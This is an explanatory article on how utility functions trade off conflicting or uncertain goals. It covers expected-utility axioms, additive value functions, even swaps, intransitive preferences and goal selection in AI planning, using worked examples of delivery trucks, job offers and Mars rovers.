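# How utility functions trade off goals that cannot all be achieved

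## What goals leave undecided and what a utility function adds

A utility function assigns a number to each possible result of a choice, so that an agent (a person, a firm, a robot) can compare results that serve its goals to different degrees. It is most useful when the agent has several goals and cannot count on achieving them all. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century and belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Economists, engineers and computer scientists all use utility functions.

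In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe two kinds of case in which "goals have trouble". In the first, an agent's goals conflict, as speed and safety do for an automated taxi, so it can achieve only some of them. The utility function then "specifies the appropriate trade-off". In the second, the agent has several goals and can't be certain of achieving any of them. Utility then lets it weigh the likelihood of success against the importance of each goal. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the third edition (2010), repeats the passage almost word for word but calls goals "inadequate" in these cases.

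### What a goal settles

A goal divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that do not. An outcome is a full description of everything that results from an agent's choice and matters to the agent. If a taxi passenger's goal is to reach a destination, the goal does not distinguish between the rides that end there, though some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) tried to give the goals of AI planning programs a basis in decision theory, and it began from two problems with goals. They give no way to choose among plans that all succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed.

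An outcome that achieves a goal can be worse than one that doesn't, so a goal can't be read as ranking every outcome that achieves it above every outcome that doesn't. Wellman and Doyle give the example of the hungry monkey, a stock figure of planning research, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas. If having bananas were all that mattered, a monkey that spent all day getting one bad banana would have made no mistake.

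Their own definition compares outcomes only when other things are equal. Describe each outcome by a pair: whether a condition *g* holds, and an entry *r* that records everything else. Then *g* is a goal if, for every *r* that can occur both with *g* and without it,

(*g*, *r*) ≽ (not *g*, *r*),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The goal is strict if the preference is strict for at least one *r*. Other circumstances can therefore make a goal irrelevant, but they can never make the agent prefer to miss it.

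Whether a condition counts as a goal depends on how one describes the rest of the outcome. Wellman and Doyle's example is a person who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the description lists rain separately, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. The usual fix is to look for a more fundamental goal, such as staying dry, or to limit the raincoat goal to rainy days.

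### A truck with two deliveries

Suppose a truck leaves a depot with medicine for a clinic and food for a school. The dispatcher's goals are the two deliveries, and the truck may make both, only one, or neither. Under Wellman and Doyle's rule for deriving a ranking from a set of goals, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets and the two are otherwise the same. This rule puts "both" first and "neither" last. It does not rank "medicine only" against "food only", because each meets a goal that the other fails.

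The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared. Wellman and Doyle prove that, where every combination of entries in the description is possible, their rule captures everything that follows from goals alone, so no other reading of the two goals would rank the remaining pairs. Two dispatchers can have exactly the same goals even if one would rather supply the clinic and the other would rather supply the school.

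With two goals, the rule leaves only one of the six pairs of outcomes unranked, but the unranked share grows quickly as goals are added. With *n* goals there are 2ⁿ combinations of success and failure, and the rule ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ of the pairs. For three goals it leaves 9 of 28 pairs unranked, and for ten goals about 89 percent of more than half a million. These counts assume that the outcomes are the same in everything except the goals, which the rule requires in order to rank them. If the trips also differ in fuel, the rule does not even rank "both deliveries, forty litres burnt" above "neither delivery, thirty-nine litres burnt".

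A utility function puts a number on every outcome and so leaves no pair open. For the truck, with fuel and everything else held fixed, suppose the numbers are these:

| Outcome | Clinic gets medicine | School gets food | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | 0 |
| Food only | no | yes | 0.3 |
| Medicine only | yes | no | 0.7 |
| Both | yes | yes | 1 |

"Medicine only" now ranks above "food only". The two middle numbers add up to 1, so each delivery is worth the same amount whether or not the other succeeds. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the theory doesn't require it.

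If the truck always got through, only the order of these numbers would matter. The dispatcher could replace them with 0, 1, 2 and 3, or with 0, 0.69, 0.7 and 1, and would still make the same choices. A function whose numbers only rank outcomes is called a value function. *Utility Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, points out that such a function exists for any finite set of outcomes as long as the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons never form a cycle.

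### Choosing between lotteries

When a truck might break down or a road might flood, the results of a choice are uncertain, and a ranking of outcomes is no longer enough to choose by. The Toronto notes illustrate this with a robot fetching a drink for someone who likes coffee best, then orange juice, then tea. There is some chance that nobody has made coffee, which would mean a half-hour delay, and the robot has only enough charge to check one place. As that chance rises from 2 percent to 20 to 95, the robot should presumably switch from coffee to juice at some point, but the ranking of the three drinks does not determine where.

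The agent here has to compare lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance of "both" and a 40 percent chance of "neither". The natural way to score a lottery is to average the numbers assigned to its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But if the numbers only rank the outcomes, the average is meaningless, because other numbers with the same ranking can give a different answer about which lottery is better. Many economists in the early twentieth century held that utility was only a ranking, which called averaging into question.

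John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the difficulty in their 1944 book on game theory. (Frank Ramsey had found a similar way out in 1926.) They started from the agent's preferences among lotteries, and showed that if those preferences meet certain conditions, numbers that one can legitimately average come out of them. In the form now usual there are four conditions, or axioms. Write *P*, *Q* and *R* for any lotteries, including those that give one outcome for certain:

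- Completeness: the agent prefers *P* to *Q*, prefers *Q* to *P*, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if *P* is at least as good as *Q*, and *Q* at least as good as *R*, then *P* is at least as good as *R*.
- Continuity: if *P* is better than *Q* and *Q* is better than *R*, then some mixture of *P* and *R* is better than *Q*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *Q*.
- Independence: if *P* is better than *Q*, then a chance *p* of *P* with *R* otherwise is better than the same chance *p* of *Q* with *R* otherwise, for every *p* above 0 and below 1.

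Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, defend completeness by arguing that agents have to act, and that doing nothing is often an action too. But an agent can end up with one of two options without having a preference between them, and some theorists reject completeness for that reason. Their argument for transitivity is stronger. An agent that prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* will pay a little for each swap around the circle, and will end up with the option it started with and less money.

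Even so, transitivity requires very fine judgment. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone choosing among $35, $36, and a fair coin flip for $0 or $100. This person surely prefers $36 to $35, yet may well be indifferent between the coin flip and each of those sums. Transitivity rules this out, because someone indifferent between the flip and each sum would also have to be indifferent between the two sums.

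The continuity axiom rules out goals so important that no chance of gain elsewhere could justify any risk to them. Fishburn tests it with a choice between a sure $1 and a gamble that pays $2 unless a new penny lands heads *n* times in a row, in which case you are executed. Anyone who would refuse the gamble for every *n* violates continuity. With a hundred flips, the chance of execution is about one in 10³⁰. Defenders of the axiom often point out that this is far below the risks people accept when they cross a street. Without the axiom, an agent can give one goal strict priority over another.

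The argument for independence is that a choice should not depend on what would happen if the choice turned out not to matter. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the truck follows the dispatcher's instructions or does something else, which is the same whatever the instructions were. If the dispatcher prefers plan *P* to plan *Q*, then *P* is also the better instruction to send before the coin lands. Many people find this principle convincing, although real choices often violate it. Fishburn reports that many regard independence as the core of the theory, since without it there would be no reason to take an average.

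### What the theorem proves

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent prefers *P* to *Q* exactly when

Σ *P*(*x*) *u*(*x*) > Σ *Q*(*x*) *u*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that lottery *P* gives outcome *x*, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery, and *u* is the agent's utility function.

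Poole and Mackworth give a short proof that also explains what a number such as 0.7 means. It starts with the best and worst outcomes, which for the truck are "both" and "neither". The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that this probability exists. A utility of 0.7 for "medicine only" means that the dispatcher is indifferent between a certain delivery of medicine alone and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of both deliveries and a 30 percent chance of neither. For a certain delivery of food alone, the matching gamble has only a 30 percent chance of both.

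It remains to show that averaging is correct. Suppose a plan gives a 60 percent chance of "medicine only", a 20 percent chance of "food only" and a 20 percent chance of "neither". By independence, the dispatcher can replace each of these outcomes with its matching gamble and be no better or worse off. After the replacement only "both" and "neither" remain, and the chance of "both" is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48.

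The same steps turn every other plan into a gamble with some chance of "both" and "neither" otherwise. Of two such gambles, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of the better outcome, which also has the higher expected utility.

The theorem starts with an agent's preferences among lotteries and constructs utilities to fit them, so the option with the highest expected utility is simply the one the agent already prefers. It is not an instruction to maximize some inner quantity of satisfaction, as people sometimes assume. A dispatcher who has no idea how to compare a sure delivery to the clinic with a gamble on both cannot work out the answer from the axioms alone. But because the axioms require preferences to be consistent, a few judgments about simple gambles are enough to fix the ranking of every complicated one.

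The numbers are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as on a temperature scale. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function represents them by its averages. Multiplying the truck's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 8, 12 and 15, and leaves every choice the same. Ratios of utilities depend on the scale, so they don't show how many times better one outcome is than another. The ratio of "medicine only" to "food only" is 7 to 3 on the original scale and 12 to 8 on the new one. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from "neither" to "medicine only" is seven-thirds of the step from "neither" to "food only" on both scales.

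Squaring the numbers, however, can change which lottery the agent chooses. The squares are 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1, which have the same order as before, so they work equally well as a value function. But suppose the dispatcher can choose between a sure delivery of medicine and a fair coin flip between "both" and "neither". The sure delivery has the higher average on the original numbers, 0.7 to 0.5, while the coin flip has the higher average on the squared numbers, 0.5 to 0.49. A utility function is a value function whose averages also rank lotteries correctly.

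### All-or-nothing goals in planning programs

For much of the 1990s, most planning software judged a plan only by whether it achieved its goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996. They found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and stated clearly what counted as success. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held when the plan finished, and all successful plans were equally good. Eight of the other 12 used the richer model that Haddawy and Hanks were proposing. Haddawy and Hanks classified the papers themselves and were arguing for their own model, but the majority would remain even if quite a few papers were classified differently.

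An all-or-nothing goal amounts to a simple utility function that assigns one high number to every outcome that meets the goal and one low number to all the rest. Haddawy and Hanks showed in 1990 that this is the only kind of utility function for which maximizing the probability of the goal always maximizes expected utility. With any other kind, it can lead to a much worse choice, as the truck example shows. Suppose the program's goal is to make both deliveries. Plan *A* has a 50 percent chance of making both and otherwise delivers nothing. Plan *B* has a 45 percent chance of making both and otherwise delivers only the medicine. A program that maximizes the chance of its goal picks *A*. On the dispatcher's utilities, *A* is worth 0.5 and *B* is worth 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.835.

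The programmers had good reason to accept this, because goals make the search for a plan much easier. A program can match a stated goal against the effects of the available actions, pick one that would achieve it, then work backwards to whatever that action requires. A utility function with no visible structure gives the program nothing to work back from. In the worst case, the program has to construct complete plans, generate every possible outcome of each, and compare them two at a time. Haddawy and Hanks therefore kept explicit goals in their model and built the utility function from a separate utility for each goal and another for the resources the plan uses up.

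## Tradeoff rates between goals when outcomes are certain

When an agent knows what each option will lead to, it only has to rank the outcomes, so a value function is enough. In *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) set the problem out as a grid with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. An attribute is a measured way in which outcomes differ, such as cost, time or whether a given goal is met. One option is rarely best in every column, and Bell and colleagues warn that there is "no magic formula" for deciding how much of one attribute to give up for another.

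Suppose someone has five job offers that differ only in monthly pay and yearly leave:

| Offer | Monthly pay | Days of leave |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 20 |
| B | 15,000 | 10 |
| C | 13,000 | 15 |
| D | 11,500 | 18 |
| E | 14,500 | 10 |

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Offer A dominates D because it has more pay and more leave. Offer B dominates E because it has the same leave and pays 500 more. Anyone who likes more pay and more leave, other things equal, can rule out D and E without deciding how much either attribute matters.

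The remaining offers, A, B and C, make up the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An available option is on the frontier if every available alternative that is better on one attribute is worse on another. Dominance doesn't determine which of the three to choose, because switching from one to another always gains pay and loses leave, or the reverse.

Striking out dominated options is safe only if the columns cover everything the person cares about. If offer D were the only job near home, it would belong back on the list. Longer lists of attributes also make dominance rarer. If options scored independently on each of *n* attributes, with no ties, the chance that one of two options dominated the other would be 2¹⁻ⁿ, or one in two for two attributes and one in 512 for ten. Dominance is often even rarer among real options because, as Bell and colleagues point out, cutting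 costs usually cuts benefits too.

### What a day of leave is worth

The tradeoff rate between two attributes is the amount of one that exactly makes up for losing one unit of the other. For example, one job offer, B, might pay 3,000 a month more than another, A, but give 10 fewer days of leave. The tradeoff rate here is the amount of monthly pay that makes up for losing a day of leave. A is better if that rate is above 300, and B is better if it is below. At a rate of 400, A's extra leave is worth 4,000 of monthly pay, which is more than the 3,000 that B adds.

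The pay is monthly and the leave is yearly, so the two need to be compared over the same period. A person who gives up 300 a month for one more day off each year gives up 3,600 a year. With 260 working days in a year, both jobs pay less than 700 a day, so the extra day off costs more than five days' earnings. Someone who thought 300 was a fair price might reconsider after seeing the yearly figure.

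If the rate is a fixed number *r*, a suitable value function is

*v* = pay + *r* × days of leave.

At *r* = 400, offer A scores 20,000 while B and C score 19,000 each. C beats A only if a day of leave is worth less than 200, and beats B only if a day is worth more than 400, so no fixed rate puts C first. Yet C is on the frontier, and a sensible person could well prefer it, because the tradeoff rate may change with how much leave the person already has.

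Suppose each day up to the fifteenth is worth 450 of monthly pay, and each day after that is worth 150. Offer A is then worth 12,000 + 15 × 450 + 5 × 150 = 19,500. Offer B is worth 15,000 + 10 × 450, which is also 19,500. Offer C is worth 13,000 + 15 × 450 = 19,750, so it is the best offer. The ten extra days in A compared with B are still worth 300 each on average, but the first five are worth three times as much as the last five.

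### Indifference curves

On a graph with leave along the bottom and pay up the side, each offer is a point. An indifference curve joins the points that a person considers equally good, and its steepness at any point is the tradeoff rate there. For a smooth value function *v* of pay *p* and leave *l*,

tradeoff rate = (∂*v*/∂*l*) / (∂*v*/∂*p*),

which is the value of slightly more leave divided by the value of slightly more pay. A fixed rate gives parallel straight lines. If leave becomes less valuable as it accumulates, the curves are steep where leave is scarce and flatten out where it is plentiful. The rate can depend on pay too. If an extra 1,000 matters less to someone who earns more, that person will give up more pay for the same day off.

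Pareto imagined finding such a curve by adjusting one bundle of goods until a person could no longer choose between it and another. According to Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone made the first actual attempt in 1930. He asked a woman to compare a starting bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 other combinations. He then drew a curve with the combinations she preferred above it, as far as possible, and the rest below. The formula that fitted best was

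*v* = *k*₁ log *x*₁ + *k*₂ log *x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the quantities of the two goods and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants.

If the two constants are equal, eight hats with eight pairs of shoes is as good as four hats with sixteen pairs, since the products are the same. But the tradeoff rate between hats and shoes is very different at these two points. Someone with eight of each needs a little over one extra pair to make up for losing a hat, while someone with four hats and sixteen pairs needs more than five.

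Thurstone checked his result by estimating the constants from choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats, then using them to predict the choices between shoes and overcoats, which he did quite well. Economists at the time objected that the woman was choosing among imaginary goods. Thurstone had also set aside some of her choices to get a smooth curve, so the experiment is better evidence that one person's tradeoffs were roughly consistent than that they followed a logarithmic law.

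### When a value function can be a sum

Thurstone's formula has a separate term for each good, and the scores for the job offers have a separate term for pay and for leave. The general form is

*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, explain why analysts want the utility function to be a sum. People can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but they struggle when the processor, screen, memory and price differ as well. If the function is a sum, an analyst can build all of it from comparisons in which only a few attributes vary.

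With three or more attributes, the main condition for writing utility as a sum of one term per attribute is mutual preferential independence. This means that when outcomes share the same levels of some attributes, their ranking does not depend on those levels. Any sum meets this condition, because equal terms cancel. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that the condition is also sufficient for a sum if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and at least three attributes matter. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that it is enough to test pairs of attributes that overlap in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. For ten attributes, that means testing 9 pairs instead of 45.

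The condition can fail when distance from family is added as a third attribute of the job offers. Suppose a day of leave is worth 200 of monthly pay to someone who lives near their family and 400 to someone who lives far away. This person always prefers more pay, more leave and a shorter distance, whatever the other two attributes are. But they choose B over A if both jobs are near the family, and A over B if both are far away. A sum of separate terms for pay, leave and distance can't reproduce this, because the distance term is the same for both jobs and so can't change their ranking. One possible repair is to replace leave with a more fundamental attribute, such as time spent with family.

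With only two attributes, all that is left of the condition is that the ranking of levels on one attribute must not depend on the level of the other. This is too weak to guarantee a sum. Imagine an aid agency that sends rice and beans to a village. Each tonne of either is worth 1 to the agency, and each tonne of rice that villagers can eat with a tonne of beans is worth 1 more, so

*v* = rice + beans + the smaller of the two.

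More rice is always better and so is more beans. Writing the tonnes of rice first, the agency is indifferent between (1, 4) and (2, 2), which are both worth 6. It is also indifferent between (2, 6) and (3, 4), both worth 10. Now suppose some other value function gave the same ranking as a sum, with a term *R* for rice and a term *B* for beans. Then

*R*(1) + *B*(4) = *R*(2) + *B*(2) and
*R*(2) + *B*(6) = *R*(3) + *B*(4).

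Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves *R*(1) + *B*(6) = *R*(3) + *B*(2). The agency would then have to be indifferent between (1, 6) and (3, 2), but it values the first at 8 and the second at 7. The extra requirement for two attributes, the Thomsen condition, is that whenever two indifferences have terms that cancel in this way, the third indifference must also hold.

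Abdellaoui and Gonzales list further technical conditions. The most demanding is that a person can nearly always offset a change in one attribute by adjusting another, which makes sense for money or time but not for the number of rooms in a flat. It fails completely for goals that an outcome either meets or misses. With up to four such goals, independence still guarantees that a sum can reproduce the ranking. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of all the combinations of five goals that satisfies independence but that no sum can reproduce.

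When the theorems apply, they fix the terms almost completely. A person can multiply all the terms by the same positive number, or add a constant to any of them, but rescaling only one term changes the tradeoff rates. A sum that ranks sure outcomes correctly will still rank some lotteries wrongly unless the person's preferences among lotteries depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, a condition called additive independence.

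### Even swaps

A person can also make a consistent choice without writing down a value function. In *Even Swaps* (2020, first published in 1998), Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa recommend changing the options on paper until one dominates the others. In an even swap, the person changes one attribute of an option, then changes another by just enough to leave the option as good as before. Once all the options are equal on an attribute, the person can cross it out.

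Suppose the earlier offers also differ in commute, which is 40 minutes for A and C and 60 minutes for B. The person still values each day of leave at 450 up to the fifteenth and at 150 after that, and would give up 1,500 of monthly pay to cut B's commute to 40 minutes.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers as made | 12,000; 20 days; 40 min | 15,000; 10 days; 60 min | 13,000; 15 days; 40 min |
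| Cut B's commute by 20 min and its pay by 1,500 | 12,000; 20 days | 13,500; 10 days | 13,000; 15 days |
| Give B 5 more days and cut its pay by 2,250 | 12,000; 20 days | 11,250; 15 days | 13,000; 15 days |
| Take 5 days from A and raise its pay by 750 | 12,750; 15 days | struck out | 13,000; 15 days |

After the first swap, all three commutes are equal, so the commute no longer affects the choice. After the next swap, C dominates B, and after the last, C also dominates A. Each swap moves an offer along one of the person's indifference curves, so the altered offer is exactly as good as the original. If C is better than the altered A, then by transitivity it is also better than the original A.

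The person only has to judge what five particular days of leave are worth in a particular job, not how important leave is in general. Because each judgment is about a specific case, the method doesn't need the value function to be a sum. But crossed-out attributes can still affect later swaps. If a long commute makes days off more valuable, the person has to keep the shared 40-minute commute in mind when judging those swaps.

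Making *m* options equal on all but one of *n* attributes can take (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) swaps, or 216 for ten options with 25 attributes. Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, reduced this work by modelling the person's preferences during the swaps. The model helps to find practically dominated options, which are slightly better than another option on some attribute but so much worse on others that no plausible tradeoff would make them preferable.

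### Counting wins

A quicker method is to count the attributes on which each option wins. Benjamin Franklin, who recommended listing pros and cons in a letter of 1772, also weighed them. He cancelled pros against cons only when they seemed equal in weight, so one pro could cancel two cons. A bare count ignores these weights, so a job that pays 10 a month more and has a commute one minute shorter beats a job with ten more days of leave by two attributes to one. The result also depends on how someone writes the list, since entering basic pay and bonus separately counts pay twice.

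Counting can even fail to produce a ranking. Kenneth May, an American mathematician, saw that a person who counts attributes can run into the paradox of majority voting, in which a group prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* although each voter has a consistent ranking. He tested the idea on 62 college students by asking them to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners, whom Fishburn describes as follows:

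| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| *y* | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| *z* | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Partner *x* beats *y* on intelligence and wealth, *y* beats *z* on intelligence and looks, and *z* beats *x* on looks and wealth. According to Moscati, May showed the students one pair at a time, on separate occasions, and did not let them say they were indifferent. Seventeen of the 62 students chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*.

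No value function, whether or not it is a sum, can represent these 17 sets of choices, because it would need *v*(*x*) > *v*(*y*) > *v*(*z*) > *v*(*x*), which would make *v*(*x*) greater than itself. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". That conclusion is broad for an experiment in which 45 of the 62 students chose consistently.

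It is also unclear why the 17 students' choices formed a circle. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce about eight cycles in each direction, and all 17 went the same way. May's explanation was that they preferred whichever partner won on two attributes out of three. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that counting cycles across people who answer each question once can't distinguish inconsistent preferences from changing ones. Suppose a student looks at just one attribute each time, chosen at random, and picks the partner who is best on it. This student has a consistent ranking at every moment, but will choose *x* over *y* two times in three, and likewise *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. The chance of a cycle in May's direction is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, against 1 in 27 for the other direction. Among 62 such students, we would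 expect about 18 cycles in May's direction and 2 in the other, which is close to the 17 and 0 he found.

Repeating the questions helps to distinguish these explanations. Moscati describes an experiment in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to pick the more serious crime in every pair from a list of 13, then asked them again two months later. More than 90 percent of the cycles in the first round did not recur in the second, and the rest involved crimes that the students had rated almost equal. Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, returned to May's subject by asking people to choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, and found that they rarely chose in cycles. But Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as further evidence of what people preferred, and found some cycles in two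 existing datasets that random variation around consistent preferences could not explain.

Fishburn thinks that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences, and describes models that allow them. One model compares two options attribute by attribute, transforms each difference in value, and adds the results. If the transformation leaves the differences unchanged, the model gives the same ranking as an additive value function. If it makes small differences count almost as much as large ones, the model comes close to counting the attributes on which each option is better, and cycles become possible. The drawback is that a cycle has no best option. Whichever partner a student in May's cycle picks, the student would rather have another. To fit any value function, the student would have to reverse at least one of the three choices.

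## Choosing which goals to pursue when resources cover only some

A planning program usually has to work out its own options, whereas the job offers in the last section were already listed. It can often achieve any one of its goals but lacks the time, fuel or money to achieve them all. Smith (2004) named this problem in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* and described several cases from NASA, where he worked. Astronomers request far more observations from the Hubble telescope than it can make, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that geologists want to examine. The all-or-nothing planning programs of the time, which accepted a plan only if it achieved every goal, were little help with such problems.

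### A budget or a price

Write *u*(*g*) for the utility of a goal *g*, and *c*(*π*) for the total cost of the actions in a plan *π*. For now, the utilities of separate goals simply add up, and every action works as expected. In Smith's form of the problem, called oversubscription planning, there is a fixed budget *b*, and the best plan

maximizes Σ *u*(*g*) subject to *c*(*π*) ≤ *b*,

where the sum runs over the goals that the plan achieves. van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrated on a form called net benefit. It has no budget, and the best plan

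maximizes Σ *u*(*g*) − *c*(*π*).

Net benefit subtracts cost from utility, so both have to be in the same unit. If the cost is energy, someone has to decide how much utility a unit of energy is worth. A budget doesn't require that decision, because the agent can use energy up to the limit without penalty and none beyond it. The two forms can also lead to different choices about a goal that the agent has enough energy to achieve. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008) point out in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* that the plan with the highest net benefit may leave out a goal simply because it costs more than it is worth.

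### A rover with ten units of energy

A rover has 10 units of energy and three goals, A, B and C. Their utilities are 10, 7 and 6, and they require 6, 5 and 5 units of energy. The table shows how much energy each set of goals would use if the rover made a separate trip for each goal, and how much it would use if A and B could share a trip.

| Goals achieved | Total utility | Energy, separate trips | Energy, A and B share a journey |
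|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| A and C | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| B and C | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 23 | 16 | 14 |

When each goal needs a separate trip, a simple method is to go through the goals from most to least valuable and accept each one that still fits. Accepting A leaves 4 units of energy, too few for B or C. Ranking the goals by utility per unit of energy gives the same result, because A still comes first, with 1.67 against 1.4 for B and 1.2 for C. Both methods give a total utility of 10, while B and C together use all 10 units and are worth 13.

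With separate trips, this is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. A program can solve it exactly by adding one goal at a time and recording the best total for every budget from 0 to 10. With only A and B available, the best total is 7 for a budget of 5 and 10 for a budget of 10. When C is added, the program compares the old total of 10 with the value of C plus the best use of the other 5 units, which is 6 + 7 = 13. If each goal uses a whole number of units, the work grows with the number of goals times the size of the budget, so even fairly large problems are manageable.

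No fixed utility penalty per unit of energy would lead the rover to choose B and C, the best use of 10 units. With separate trips, maximizing utility minus the total penalty means pursuing every goal whose utility per unit of energy exceeds the penalty per unit. The rover therefore pursues all three goals if the penalty is below 1.2, A and B if it is between 1.2 and 1.4, only A if it is between 1.4 and 1.67, and none if it is higher. Similarly, one of the job offers was on the Pareto frontier, but no fixed tradeoff rate ranked it first.

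If A and B can share a journey, together they need 9 units of energy instead of 11. They then fit within the budget and have a total utility of 17, so the best set changes from B and C to A and B, even though each goal has the same utility as before and needs the same energy on its own. Sharing a journey also affects net benefit. If each unit of energy used reduces net benefit by 1.8, pursuing A alone would give a net benefit of −0.8 and B alone −2, but pursuing both would give 0.8.

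### Costs that depend on the route

When one journey can serve several goals, choosing among them is harder than filling a knapsack. An item's weight is known in advance and stays the same whatever else is packed. But to know what a set of goals requires, a planner must find the plan that achieves them all with the fewest resources, which can be very hard. Twenty goals form more than a million sets, each with its own best plan.

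In Smith's example, a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving from its starting point to either of two rocks takes 4 units, and driving between the rocks takes 2. Photographing a rock takes 1 unit, and sampling the first rock takes 3. The rover can drive to the first rock, photograph it, then drive to the second and photograph that, using exactly 8 units. It can also use 8 units to sample and photograph the first rock. Measured separately from the starting point, the sample takes 7 units and each photograph takes 5. Adding these totals would make it seem that the rover can achieve only one of the three goals, because the sum counts the drive from the start more than once.

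Smith turned the choice of goals into an orienteering problem, a relative of the travelling salesman problem in which the salesman has a fixed amount of fuel and tries to collect as much prize money as possible. Each experiment becomes a city next to its rock, with its scientific value as the prize. A program finds a good route, then passes the goals to an ordinary planner in the order of the route. The planner still has to work out the details, because experiments can share steps other than travel. For instance, taking a sample and taking a close-up photograph both require the rover to extend its arm.

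The map can include more than location. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up, the map needs two copies of every place, one with the instrument on and one with it off. A second such instrument doubles the map's size again, so the method is only practical when a few facts account for most of the interaction between goals.

Smith tested the method on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks. Its plans were typically 10 to 30 percent better on average than those of planners that chose goals greedily. The advantage was largest when the goals were widely scattered, and it disappeared as energy became plentiful. Smith called these results preliminary. His program could not yet automatically determine which facts belonged on the map.

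A planner that chooses its goals before planning can also miss conflicts among three or more goals if it only checks them in pairs. Benton and colleagues give an example with three blocks, where the goals are to have *a* on *b*, *b* on *c*, and *c* on *a*. Any two of these are possible together, but all three are not. Benton and colleagues tested AltWlt, a planner that works this way, on five groups of problems from the 2006 International Planning Competition. In four groups, it chose sets of goals for which it then found no solution. In the fifth, where goals rarely ruled each other out, it solved 16 of 20 problems. For 12 of those, it found better plans than Benton and colleagues' own planner, usually in less time. Choosing goals first can therefore work very well when they compete mainly for resources.

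### Discarding unfinished plans

Another approach is to choose goals and actions together, and abandon an unfinished plan once it can no longer turn out best. Williamson and Hanks (1994) did this in *Utility-Directed Planning* with a program called PYRRHUS. In their utility function, which is of a kind Haddawy and Hanks had proposed, each goal has its full value until a deadline and loses value after it. Using more of any resource always lowers utility.

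These restrictions let a program compute an upper bound on the utility of an unfinished plan. A simple bound counts the full value of every goal the plan could still achieve on time and subtracts only the resources it has already committed. If a finished plan has higher utility than this bound, the program can discard the unfinished plan and every way of completing it.

In the rover example with a shared journey and no budget, suppose each unit of energy used subtracts 1 from a plan's net benefit. Goals A and B are worth 17 together, and a finished plan for them uses 9 units, so its net benefit is 8. The three goals are worth 23 in total, so an unfinished plan that already uses 16 units can't end up with more than 7. The program can drop it without working out the remaining steps.

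In simulated transport problems, Williamson and Hanks found that the difficulty of finding the best plan depended heavily on the utility function. Finding the best plan was sometimes much easier than finding any plan that met an all-or-nothing goal, and sometimes harder. This contradicted many researchers' assumption that looking for the best plan always makes planning slower.

### Estimates from simplified plans

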